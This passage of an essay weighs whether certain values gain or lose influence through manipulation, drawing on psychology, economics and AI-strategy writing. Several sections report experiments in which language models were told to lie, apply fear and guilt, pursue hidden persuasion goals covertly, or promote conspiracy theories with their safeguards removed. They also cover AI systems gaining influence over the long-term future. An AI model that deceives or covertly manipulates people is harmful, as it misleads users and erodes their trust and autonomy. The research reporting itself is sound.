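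A better argument is that our reactions respond to something irrelevant, such as whether we kill with our hands or with a switch. Berker replies that this argument does not need the neuroscience. The claim that this difference is irrelevant is a moral judgement, which a brain scan cannot settle. Anyone who accepts it already has a reason to distrust the reaction, whichever part of the brain it comes from.

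Greene responded to the criticism in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), and in a 2014 article he gave an example of what science can add. If a study shows that a defendant's race affects jurors' verdicts, we still need the moral judgement that race shouldn't matter, but without the study we might not have known that it did. This seems right, and it is compatible with Berker's main point that experiments can reveal what people respond to but not whether they ought to respond to it.

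The same applies to manipulation. An experiment could show that haste moves people towards rules against harming, and so favours moral views based on such rules. Whether haste leads people into error depends on the baseline chosen for correct judgment.

### Low-effort thinking and conservatism

A similar claim about politics bears directly on the movements for order and liberty. Eidelman, Crandall and colleagues (2012), in *Low-Effort Thought Promotes Political Conservatism*, argue that people become more conservative when they think less. They ran four studies:

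- Outside a bar, 85 drinkers answered political questions and took a breath test. Those with more alcohol in their blood gave more conservative answers, even after controls for sex, education and political identification.
- Among 38 students, those who had to keep track of musical tones while answering were more conservative than those who did not.
- People under time pressure endorsed conservative terms more.
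- So did people whom the researchers told to give their first response, compared with people told to think carefully.

The terms in the last study included "authority" and "law and order", according to Pacific Standard's *Is Conservatism Our Default Ideology?* (2012). Crandall says in the University of Kansas' *Distractions, quick thinking lead to conservative thoughts, research finds* (2012) that liberal and libertarian ideas are harder to think about. If so, an overloaded public would favour order over liberty. He also stresses that conservatives can be thoughtful and that the claim is only about people's first reactions.

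The evidence is weak. Drinkers were not randomly assigned their drinks, so something else about the heavier drinkers may explain their answers. The second study had only 19 students in each group, so it was likely to detect an effect only if it was very large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Another limitation is that most participants were political centrists.

*Hierarchy, Dominance, and Deliberation* (2015) reports six further studies, in which alcohol, distraction, tiredness and haste were all associated with more support for hierarchy and, in some of the studies, less support for equality. These results make a fluke less likely, but the team included Eidelman and Crandall, so this is not an independent replication.

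Yilmaz and Saribay (2016), in *An attempt to clarify the link between cognitive style and political ideology*, tried the memory-task method on 104 Turkish students. Students who had to remember strings of letters and numbers were no more conservative than the rest, and their answers about two news stories were slightly less conservative. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and the strings may have been too hard, since almost nobody remembered them exactly. Dan Kahan of the Cultural Cognition Project drew attention to another failed experiment, in which prompts meant to change how people think seem to have made the more reflective participants more conservative.

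Even if the effect is real, conservatism may not cause it. The 2015 paper describes hierarchy as "early learned and highly rehearsed". Children obey parents and teachers for years before anyone asks them to defend equality, and tired people may fall back on whatever they have practised most. Someone who grew up in a commune that shared everything might then become more egalitarian after drinking. If so, overload would favour whichever values dominate people's upbringing, which could be order in one society and liberty in another. Comparing societies with different upbringings could distinguish the two explanations, but all the studies by Eidelman's team that specify a location took place in the United States.

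### One named victim for every cause

A mental shortcut that tilts judgement towards one moral view can still be useful to supporters of other views. Charities of every outlook can show a single named victim. A utilitarian charity can put a victim such as Rokia on its posters and then spend the money wherever it saves the most lives. Opponents of abortion can show one unborn child, and supporters of abortion rights can show one woman a hospital turned away.

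Suppose the films for order and liberty each convert 2% of the other side's supporters who see them. The order movement then adds a named burglary victim to its film, and its rate doubles to 4%. If the liberty movement adds a man whom the police wrongly arrested, its rate may double too, leaving neither side with an edge. But if its main complaint is mass surveillance, which does a little harm to millions of people, it has no obvious victim to film. Its rate stays at 2%, and order gains an edge of two percentage points. The edge depends on whether a cause has an identifiable victim to show, which is a narrower condition than whether its philosophy values identifiable individuals over numbers.

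Persuaders on either side can often use the other shortcuts too. Credit card companies lobbied for shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a "cash discount" instead of a "credit card surcharge", because customers mind losing a discount less than paying a surcharge. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, an investment became much more popular when the researchers presented it as the one people already held. A movement for change can try the same thing by describing its reform as a return to old freedoms.

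How a choice is presented can influence even people who reject all trade-offs. Iliev and colleagues report that when Philip Tetlock told firm opponents of a market in human organs that sales would happen only to save lives, and that the poor would get help and protection, 40% of them changed their minds. In another study, people who first read gruesome versions of a dilemma became more willing to approve of harming one person for a greater good in later versions, while those who first read versions with very large benefits became less willing. A persuader could therefore push people towards either answer by changing the order of the stories. Some of these changes of mind may be reasonable, since protection for the poor is a relevant fact, but story order shouldn't affect the answer.

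Causes whose beneficiaries live in the future have fewer options. They can invent a child of the year 2150, but viewers know she doesn't exist. If overload really does make people favour authority, the liberty movement would find it even harder to use for its own ends. It could distract its audience just as well as the order movement, but doing so would help its opponents. Its best response would be to give people time to think, and it can't do that for viewers whom the other side is keeping busy.

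## Whether holders of some values are easier to exploit

A technique that any movement can use may work better on some people than on others. If supporters of liberty are easier to frighten, flatter or cheat than supporters of order, the liberty movement will lose more people and money even if both movements campaign the same way.

### Settled and unsettled values

Wei Dai made two claims about this in 2018, while describing a world in which people use AI systems to influence one another. One is that manipulating people is easier to learn than protecting them. A manipulator can easily check whether the target now accepts the intended values or has started to behave in ways the manipulator finds useful. A fundraiser can send ten versions of a letter to a thousand people each and keep the version that brings in the most money, without knowing why it works. To learn the same way, a defender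 would need a record of which changes of mind were mistakes, and people disagree about which ones were.

This claim alone doesn't favour any human value over another, because everyone might be equally hard to defend. But Dai also thinks that people with simple values have a substantial advantage over people whose values are complicated and who are unsure what is right, both in changing other people's values and in protecting their own.

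People who are unsure of their values are harder to protect from manipulation than people who are certain. Someone who wants to find out how much liberty is worth hopes to hear arguments that will change their mind for the better. But they can't reliably tell a sound moral argument from one that only seems sound, so any channel that lets in the sound ones will let in the others too. Someone who is certain that only order matters doesn't need such arguments. They can tell their AI to block every message that might alter their values and, by their own standards, lose nothing.

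The unsure person could also cut off contact, but Dai thinks this would badly damage their moral development. They would have to avoid friends as well as strangers, since a friend may be passing on what somebody else's AI wants the person to hear. People need others to catch their mistakes. If someone working alone has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in their own reasoning, and each of four friends independently has the same chance, at least one of the five will notice it about 83% of the time. Dai thinks it plausible that explicit reasoning eventually reaches correct judgements when people have enough time and friendly company, though perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it.

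Certainty and simplicity are separate advantages, since a person can be sure of a complicated set of values or torn between two simple ones. People who are certain of their values lose little by isolating themselves, and people with simple values can more easily tell a guard what to protect.

But settled values don't make people safe. A religious believer who blocks all moral arguments still needs information about the world, and a swindler who knows what the believer wants can sell them a share in a temple that nobody will build. Uncertainty can also limit the damage from a bad argument. Suppose someone divides their donations between moral views according to how likely each seems, and a clever argument raises their confidence in one view from 5% to 15%. That view gains a tenth of their total donations. If the same argument converts someone who gives everything to one cause, the view gains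 all of their donations. Dai's argument shows that unsure people lose more by shutting others out. Whether they also lose more influence overall depends on how often each kind of person is fooled and how much influence they lose each time.

### A defender as capable as the attacker

In the exchange about AI assistants that screen messages, Christiano replied that attack and defence require much the same skill. To choose a manipulative message, an attacker has to predict that reading it will probably make Paul do something for a reason he wouldn't endorse. A defender who predicts equally well can see this too, and can block the message or warn Paul before he reads it. This weakens Dai's claim that manipulation is easier to learn, because a defender needs the same information about the letters that the fundraiser gets by testing ten of them.

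The argument holds only if the defender is about as capable as the attacker and has as much information about Paul, and if Paul lets it see his messages first. The defender must also recognise the predicted change as a mistake. That is fairly easy when the message contains a lie or a threat, but Dai's doubt about recognising errors in ethics applies when the message contains a moral argument. Good defenders also don't protect people who can't afford them or don't trust them.

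Christiano thought the defender would have other advantages. Attackers usually can't force anyone to read a message. People could also demand a deposit from strangers who want their attention, or hold them legally liable for harm, so even a defence that rarely works could make attacks unprofitable. Suppose the deposit is 50 and the defender catches one manipulative message in ten, after the harm is done. Each message then costs the attacker 5 on average. If one message in 300 succeeds and a success is worth 1,000, each message brings in only about 3.3, so the attack loses money. It would be profitable if a convert were worth 10,000, though. The deposit might also deter a poor stranger with a sincere argument.

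On moral questions, Christiano suggested that people could tell their AI not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good, and leave the hardest questions until the dangerous period was over. He was more worried that people would go on arguing online and tell their AI not to protect them. Settled people lose nothing by waiting, but unsure people have to put off learning what they want to know. The delay could be long. Wei Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which means working out what makes philosophical reasoning correct.

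Christiano thought the whole problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though not especially hard in principle. He compared it to computer security, where some people are much more careful than others. He expected the most easily manipulated people to "drop out", in some sense, of influencing the future for a time. Many might return later, for example because states still cared about their welfare.

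### When dropping out changes the balance

Suppose that 500 people support order and 500 support liberty, all with equal influence, and that manipulation causes 200 of them to drop out. If each movement loses 100, their shares stay at 50%. If liberty loses 150 and order loses 50, liberty's share falls to about 44%. Even enormous differences in how easily people are fooled therefore favour one movement only if they are correlated with people's values.

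Influence matters as well as numbers. If each movement loses 100 people, but those who leave the movement for order owned most of its money, order loses some of its share of influence even though the headcounts still match.

Losses that are equal between two movements can also be unequal between other groups. Suppose that half the members of each movement are certain of their views and half hold them tentatively, and that only tentative people drop out, 100 from each movement. The order and liberty movements are still equal in size, but tentative people have fallen from 50% of the total to 37.5%. Dai's argument predicts this kind of shift, but most of the available evidence compares the political left with the right.

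### Partisan bias in liberals and conservatives

Much of that evidence concerns partisan bias, people's tendency to judge the same information more favourably when it suits their own side. A swindler can exploit this by posing as an ally. The bias also makes it harder for the other side to convert people, so a more biased group might lose more money to swindlers but fewer members to its opponents.

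*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants. In one of the best known, from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read invented studies of whether it deters murder. The studies' methods stayed the same while the results varied, and on average participants thought the research was better when the results supported their view. In other experiments, researchers described the same welfare policy to everyone but varied which party supposedly backed it.

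The table gives the strength of the bias as a correlation, where zero means no bias. The last column gives the range in which Ditto and colleagues expect the true correlation to fall for 95% of such studies.

| | Average | 95% confidence interval | Expected range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 | −0.038 to 0.508 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 | −0.059 to 0.569 |
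| Difference (positive if conservatives are more biased) | 0.009 | −0.020 to 0.038 | −0.175 to 0.175 |

Liberals and conservatives were both clearly biased towards information that supported their own side, by roughly half a standard deviation, and a large average difference between them is unlikely. Results varied much more in individual studies. In an experiment on health care, the bias was 0.449 for conservatives and 0.106 for liberals. In one on gun control, it was 0.270 for liberals, while conservatives preferred information that went against their side. A persuader who knows which topics bias which group could exploit such differences even if they average out to zero.

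The result may also depend on how researchers classify people as liberal or conservative. In the five studies that used opinion on a single issue, conservatives were more biased, at 0.421 compared with 0.168. In the 19 that used general ideology, liberals were slightly more biased, at 0.297 compared with 0.221. The variation between methods was not quite statistically significant.

*Tribalism is Human Nature* argues that we should expect liberals and conservatives to be equally biased, because they share an evolutionary history of conflict between groups. That history is a good reason to think everyone is capable of such bias, but a weaker reason to think both parties contain the same amount of it, since the most biased people might be drawn to one party more than the other.

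Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argued that researchers had chosen the topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to avoid differences between the two sides. They also denied that the experiments measured irrational bias. Someone with good grounds for believing that the death penalty deters murder has some reason to doubt a study that finds otherwise, just as an adult should doubt a bathroom scale that reads 20 kilograms. Baron and Jost added that other research suggests that liberals more often have good habits of forming beliefs.

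Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the topics studied included abortion, gun control, immigration, global warming and taxes. They doubted that anyone could define a representative sample of all political issues. Most of the original researchers weren't comparing liberals with conservatives, so they had little motive to favour either result.

Ditto and colleagues discussed rationality in terms of Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs. Under this rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. Suppose someone puts the odds that the death penalty deters murder at 4 to 1, and then reads a study whose result is twice as likely if it doesn't. The odds should fall to 2 to 1. If they dismiss the study only because they dislike its result,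 the odds stay at 4 to 1, and someone who does this every time can never learn that they are wrong. The meta-analysis therefore kept experiments in which participants judged the information itself and left out those that measured only their general attitudes.

As with the bathroom scale, an unwelcome result can be some evidence of a bad study. Part of the measured bias may therefore be reasonable, and it may be more reasonable on one side if that side's earlier beliefs are better founded. We can't tell without an independent standard of accuracy, which Baron and Jost asked for. But to decide whether the bias is an exploitable weakness, we need to know whether people would endorse it if they understood it. Ditto and colleagues showed 401 Americans results of this kind and report that most laypeople consider them evidence of bias. This suggests that people would not endorse it, although it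 is easier to disapprove of a bias in strangers than in oneself.

Later work has not produced agreement. A 2017 review by Jost, quoted in the blog post *Liberals and conservatives are not equivalently biased* (2017), had already pooled 181 studies with over 130,000 participants from 14 countries. Conservatism was associated with dogmatism and a need for definite answers, and liberalism with tolerance of uncertainty. But in *A critical evaluation and research agenda for the study of psychological dispositions*, Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues reanalysed evidence of this sort and found "scant support" for the supposed psychological differences. They criticised the measures and the small effects, many from unrepresentative groups of students, and pointed out that political attitudes may shape psychological dispositions as well as the reverse. In *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment* (2024),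 Ditto, Celniker and colleagues recommend that researchers stop trying to judge whether partisan bias is rational and measure what predicts it.

If Jost is right about the differences between liberals and conservatives, they could make either side easier to exploit. Dai's argument would imply that liberals are more open to manipulative moral arguments from outsiders, because they tolerate uncertainty better. Conservatives could be more vulnerable to false claims from people they already trust.

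### Who believes and shares falsehoods

Left and right differ much more clearly in sharing misinformation. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which users write notes on posts they consider misleading. A note counts as helpful only if users who normally disagree with one another rate it highly. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 19,569 notes on posts by Republicans and Democrats counted as helpful. About 70% of these were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats.

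The gap does not seem to come from how much each side posts, since Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample. Biased raters are also an unlikely explanation, because Republican posts received 60% of the notes that users proposed and 70% of those that passed. If Democrats had proposed more notes on Republican posts out of hostility, the requirement for agreement should have reduced that share. Mosleh and another team had found a similar pattern among 9,000 Twitter users around the 2020 election. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, Trump supporters shared more links to sites that even all-Republican panels rated as untrustworthy.

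But people who share more falsehoods may do so because they see more of them, not because they are easier to fool. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, found that conservatives on Twitter were more likely both to see and to share misinformation about Covid-19. *Susceptibility of conservatives to political misperceptions*, Brewminate's repost of a study, raises another possible explanation, that both sides are equally biased but the most prominent falsehoods happen to favour conservatives.

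Suppose everyone believes 40% of the falsehoods that suit their side and 10% of those that don't. If 70 of the 100 falsehoods in circulation suit the right and 30 suit the left, people on the right will believe 31 of them and people on the left 19. If 70 suited the left and 30 the right, people on the left would believe 31 and people on the right 19.

*How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* uses a mathematical model of competing media and finds that the side that starts out less popular is more likely to resort to misinformation. If real media behave this way, the side that spreads more falsehoods could change as parties gain or lose popularity.

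Which group looks easier to exploit also depends on which weakness researchers study. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages from members of Congress. A standard classifier rated the messages liberals shared as more toxic than those conservatives shared. A persuader using hostile language might therefore do better among liberals, while one using false stories did better among conservatives.

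Surveys can test more directly how well people recognise falsehoods, because everyone sees comparable material. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026) showed a representative sample of 3,025 Italians six headlines each, about the war in Ukraine, climate change or vaccination, and asked which were real. On average, people classified about 70% correctly. People on the right did slightly worse, especially on vaccination. With other traits held constant, moving from the far left to the far right was associated with about 0.7 fewer correct answers out of six. Distrust of scientists was a stronger predictor than political orientation. If distrust is the main cause, the link between politics and vulnerability to misinformation could weaken in a country where people on the left trust scientists least.

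The Italian survey also bears on Dai's argument because it measured need for closure, the desire for a definite answer rather than ambiguity. Need for closure had no correlation with scores by itself, and went with slightly better scores once the researchers controlled for other traits, even though people who strongly want certainty might be expected to seize on the first story they hear. Bertolotti and colleagues suggest that the task made these people afraid of being wrong, and therefore careful. But wanting certainty about the news isn't the same as being certain of one's values.

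*Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, however, estimates that among Twitter users who saw false stories, those inclined to believe them were more ideologically extreme than the rest. If people with extreme views also tend to be more certain, settled convictions may make people more vulnerable to falsehoods that suit them, even while protecting them from arguments for other values. Manipulation through false news might then reduce the influence of people at both ends of the political spectrum more than that of people in the middle.

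### Persuasion that moves both sides equally

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) argues that it is normal for people to think poorly of a message and still change their minds a little because of it. It finds that partisans on both sides update their views in the same direction and by roughly the same amount when they receive persuasive information. If a message raises support for a policy from 70% to 73% among Democrats, we should expect it to raise support among Republicans too, from about 30% to 33%. The book draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to EGAP's *Alexander Coppock*, and disputes the common view that people often react to unwelcome information by moving further away from it.

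Advertising seems to follow the same pattern. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The effects were small regardless of the viewer's party.

This is some of the best evidence against a large difference between targets, at least among American partisans. If the films for order and liberty worked the same way, the two movements' supporters would be about equally easy to sway. One movement could still gain from a more persuasive position or a less scrupulous campaign.

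Coppock's book concerns persuasive information, much of which may give people good reasons to change their minds. Groups that respond alike to such information may still respond differently to flattery or threats. The people in the advertising study saw ordinary campaign material, not messages that an AI system had fitted to their individual weaknesses. Comparing parties also can't show whether, within each party, people with tentative views moved further than people who were certain.

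Small average effects are also hard to compare precisely. Suppose an advertisement moves 1.2% of one party and 0.8% of the other. Even with 34,000 people, a simple comparison of yes-or-no answers would leave a standard error of about one percentage point on the difference between the parties, more than twice the difference itself. Experiments like these can therefore rule out a large short-run advantage but not a small, lasting one. Yet if a gap of 0.4 percentage points gave one value a lasting edge, that value would rise from 50% to about 60% in a hundred periods.

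### Hidden charges as a transfer

People can also lose influence by being tricked out of money, without changing their minds about any value or policy. In 2006, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson published a model of goods with hidden charges, such as a cheap printer that needs expensive ink. Naive buyers don't think about the charge when they choose a product and end up paying it, while sophisticated buyers foresee and avoid it.

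Suppose a good costs 100 to supply, half of the buyers are naive, and each naive buyer pays a hidden charge of 20. Sellers then collect an average of 10 per buyer in hidden charges, and competition forces them to pass this on by cutting the visible price to 90. Each naive buyer pays 110 in total, while each sophisticated buyer pays 90. The sellers make no extra profit, and the naive buyers in effect pay for the sophisticated buyers' discount.

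Suppose that equal numbers of buyers hold value A and value B, and that 60% of A's holders are naive but only 40% of B's are. A's holders pay an average of 102, and B's holders pay an average of 98. Without hidden charges, everyone would pay 100, so A's holders lose 2 each on average and B's holders gain 2. B's holders can gain this way without tricking anyone or knowing that they benefit.

In general, if a fraction *q* of all buyers is naive and the hidden charge is *h*, the visible price is 100 − *qh*. A group in which a fraction *a* is naive then pays an average of 100 + *h*(*a* − *q*). So a group loses money only to the extent that its share of naive buyers exceeds the share among all buyers. If every group is equally naive, the hidden charge still moves money from naive buyers to the others, but the holders of each value system together have as much as before.

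A loss of 2% on one purchase could have a proportionally larger effect on donations. Suppose that everyone has an income of 1,000, spends 100 on such goods and gives 20 to causes they believe in. If the whole difference falls on donations, A's holders would give 18 each and B's holders 22. B would then receive 55% of all donations, although the two groups have equal incomes and are equally generous.

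Avoiding the charge may also take time and effort. If each sophisticated buyer loses the equivalent of 3 this way, A's holders lose an average of 3.2 and B's gain only 0.2. The average loss per buyer is now 1.5, which is the uniform cost. The other 1.7 is a transfer from A's holders to B's.

Without competition, the money may go to the seller's owners instead. A monopolist that keeps the visible price at 100 will collect an average of 12 extra from each holder of value A and 8 from each holder of value B. If there are 100 buyers in each group and the owners all hold value A, A's holders together pay 1,200 and receive 2,000. The more naive group can therefore gain influence overall, although most of its members are poorer.

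The 60% and 40% figures are invented. Whether people notice hidden charges probably depends more on their education and experience than on their ultimate aims. But if two movements recruit from different age groups or social classes, their members could differ in how naive they are, and the transfer would still occur.

Gabaix and Laibson also explain why competition may not expose the trick. Suppose an honest seller charges 100 and warns customers about the rival's hidden charge. A naive customer who understands the warning does best to buy from the rival for 90 and avoid the hidden charge, so the honest seller has paid for the warning without gaining a customer.

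A movement could try to protect its own members instead. If A's leaders teach enough of A's holders to bring their naive fraction down to 40%, the visible price rises to 92 and both groups pay 100 on average. B's holders lose their advantage, and the naive ones pay 112 instead of 110. If the lessons reached every naive buyer, everyone would pay 100. B's naive holders would then be better off, but its sophisticated majority, who paid 90 at the start, would be worse off.

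## Whether some values leave their holders freer to exploit others

A movement can lose ground by refusing to deceive people, even if its own members are hard to deceive. In the two-film example, the liberty movement's scruples about frightening people added to the order movement's advantage. The same could happen with any kind of manipulation. People whose values forbid deceit, or prize the ability to make up one's own mind, give up a tool that others use. A weakness would then favour those willing to exploit it, even if everyone shared it equally and it suited every message equally well.

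### The argument from scruples

Christiano lists this as one way strategy-stealing can fail. People may care how they gain influence as well as what they do with it, and someone without such scruples could gain more of it. He doubts the effect will be large, because he thinks most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he isn't confident.

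Carlsmith treats a rule against lying, cheating and stealing as a competitive disadvantage that comes from the content of a person's values. Better technology doesn't remove it, because someone who holds that rule would still want an AI system that did exactly what they wanted to be honest. He also suggests that people who never stop to ask whether a tactic is wrong may have an advantage, even if they would reject the tactic on reflection. So carelessness, like a permissive moral code, can leave people freer to exploit others.

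A scruple can be more damaging than other ways of forgoing influence. Christiano gives an example in which AI systems have 1% of the world's resources. If they spent everything on shaping the distant future and humans spent only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems might end up with about 10% of the influence. He sees this as a one-time advantage, part of which the majority might win back, for example by taxing savers. But a scruple about recruitment methods can lose a movement members every year, and these losses compound.

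Someone willing to lie has more methods to choose from. If they choose well and nobody treats them differently for being willing to lie, the extra methods can't leave them worse off. But the extra methods help only if one of them works better than the best honest one. Suppose an honest film converts 2% of the other side's supporters in each period and a dishonest film converts 3%. If only the order movement will use the dishonest film, its advantage of one percentage point per period takes it from half the population to about 73% in a hundred periods. If the dishonest film also converts 2%, the liberty movement loses nothing by refusing to use it.

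People's scruples don't depend closely on whether they favour order or liberty. Many who want order think lying is a sin, and some who want liberty would lie to bring down a tyrant. The contrast is clearer between a strict moral rule against deceit and a form of utilitarianism that allows any lie with good enough consequences.

### Whether dishonest methods persuade better

Some of the largest experiments on methods of persuasion use AI systems, which researchers can instruct to argue in a particular way. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100.

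Models that used well-known psychological techniques, such as moral reframing or "deep canvassing" (listening sympathetically and drawing out personal experiences), persuaded less than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The best instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

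Training made more difference. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and the system sent that one. Freely available models had an effect of 7.3 points without this method, and the method added 2.3 points. The effects of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

These methods seem to have worked largely by putting more information into the conversation. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

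The false claims might have helped persuade people, or they might have been a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one large model to make things up. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use information, but its proportion of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. Better evidence comes from the whole set of conversations, in which false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

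A false claim may therefore persuade as well as a true one, though no better. In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up. True and false claims were associated with changes of opinion of about the same size.

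It is also unclear whether persuading people with a large number of claims exploits a weakness. Each claim might give listeners another reason, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to them. But listeners might instead treat the list's length as a sign of a strong case, and most people would probably not endorse being persuaded that way. The 2026 experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

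If true and false claims persuade equally well, being allowed to lie matters most to advocates who would otherwise run out of things to say. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction GPT-4o argued, on a 100-point scale.

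| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary model | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Ordinary model, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

GPT-4o was about equally good at spreading the theories and dispelling them when it wasn't instructed to be accurate. The instruction removed almost two thirds of its power to spread them and made no clear difference to its power to dispel them. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model, told to argue for the theory, didn't really try. In many of these it argued against the theory. When it did try, it still had only 64% of the ordinary model's effect.

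How much a movement loses by being honest depends on the position it defends. Suppose that burglary is rare and police abuse is common. A liberty movement that refuses to lie then loses little, because it has plenty of true stories, while an honest order movement has to give up its most persuasive ones. If burglary is common and police abuse is rare, the liberty movement loses more by being honest.

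A persuader can also do harm without saying anything false. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, GPT-4o raised belief in the conspiracy theories, by 5 points when instructed to be accurate and by about 11 without that instruction. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context. Someone who only avoids saying false things therefore gives up fewer ways to persuade than someone who also refuses to mislead.

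Using fear, guilt or pressure to influence people is different from telling them falsehoods. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested these techniques on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told one version to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. They gave another version the same goal without those instructions, and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

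On public policy, both versions generally persuaded more people than the cards did, and they did not differ significantly from each other, even though manipulative techniques appeared in 30% of the manipulative version's replies and 9% of the other's. In a task about investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a preference people already had, but not at reversing one. In a task about food supplements, it was better at reversing preferences. Avoiding fear and pressure may therefore make a political movement only slightly less persuasive, but have a larger effect on a seller of supplements. Neither version was fully honest, however, because both hid their aim.

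### Hidden and open persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a persuader gains by hiding what it is doing. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began looking for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

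Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the payment had been on a ballot, these effects would have equalled about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Much of the gap arose because the chatbot delivered so little covert persuasion. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a subject with many openings and added features to create more. Four in ten users never encountered it. When it came up, the relevant sentences totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people the covert arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, before it could fade.

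The experiment compared hidden persuasion with open persuasion, not false claims with true ones. The open persuader also had an advantage it would lack in ordinary life, because participants had agreed to talk to it. If only one person in twenty would agree to talk, open persuasion would move the whole population by about one point too. Hiding an aim is useful mainly when few people would listen to someone who stated it.

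### When honesty pays

Deceit can win a movement converts and still leave it worse off overall. Suppose an honest charity raises 100 a year. A dishonest one raises 130 a year until it is exposed and 40 a year after that, with a 20% chance of exposure at the end of each year. Over three years, the dishonest charity raises about 340 on average, compared with 300 for the honest one. After five years their average totals are almost equal, and from the sixth year the honest charity's total is higher.

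The threat of exposure therefore does little to deter a campaign that needs to win an election next year, or a swindler who can start again under a new name. It also deters only if exposure is likely. In the covert persuasion experiment, targeted users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much, and they didn't clearly use it less during the experiment, when the researchers were paying them to use it.

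Costello and colleagues found that deceivers can even gain trust for a while. In their first experiment, people rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, and their trust in AI rose more. After the misled participants learned of the deception and the model rebutted its own false claims, their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. So a correction can undo the damage, but these participants received it immediately, from the source that had deceived them. Many people who believe a lie never hear a correction, or hear it from someone they distrust.

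Exposure also has to harm the people responsible. If a scandal at one charity makes donors suspicious of every charity, the honest ones lose donations because of another charity's lies, on top of the donations they gave up by not lying themselves.

Scrupulous people have another advantage if they can trust one another. Christiano describes ways for people with different values to pool their resources, such as lotteries in which the winner decides how to use the money. He notes that many work much better among people who expect each other to behave decently. A movement of habitual liars may have to spend more on watching its officials.

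Suppose each movement has 1,000 to spend. Liberty spends 50 on internal checks and the rest on honest campaigning, which costs 10 per convert, so it wins 95 converts. Order spends 150 on checks and the rest on dishonest campaigning. If that costs 9 per convert, order wins about 94, and its extra spending on checks has cancelled out the advantage of lying. If it costs 8, order wins about 106 and is still ahead.

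This defence fails when people can be honest with their colleagues and dishonest with everyone else. A spy agency, for example, expects accurate reports from staff whose job is to deceive foreigners. The defence also fails when scrupulous people can't recognise each other, because swindlers have good reason to talk about integrity too.

People with scruples can also use force or law against those without them. Christiano thinks strong scruples probably break the strategy-stealing assumption "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". To do this, the majority has to agree on what counts as manipulation, detect it and be willing to punish it.

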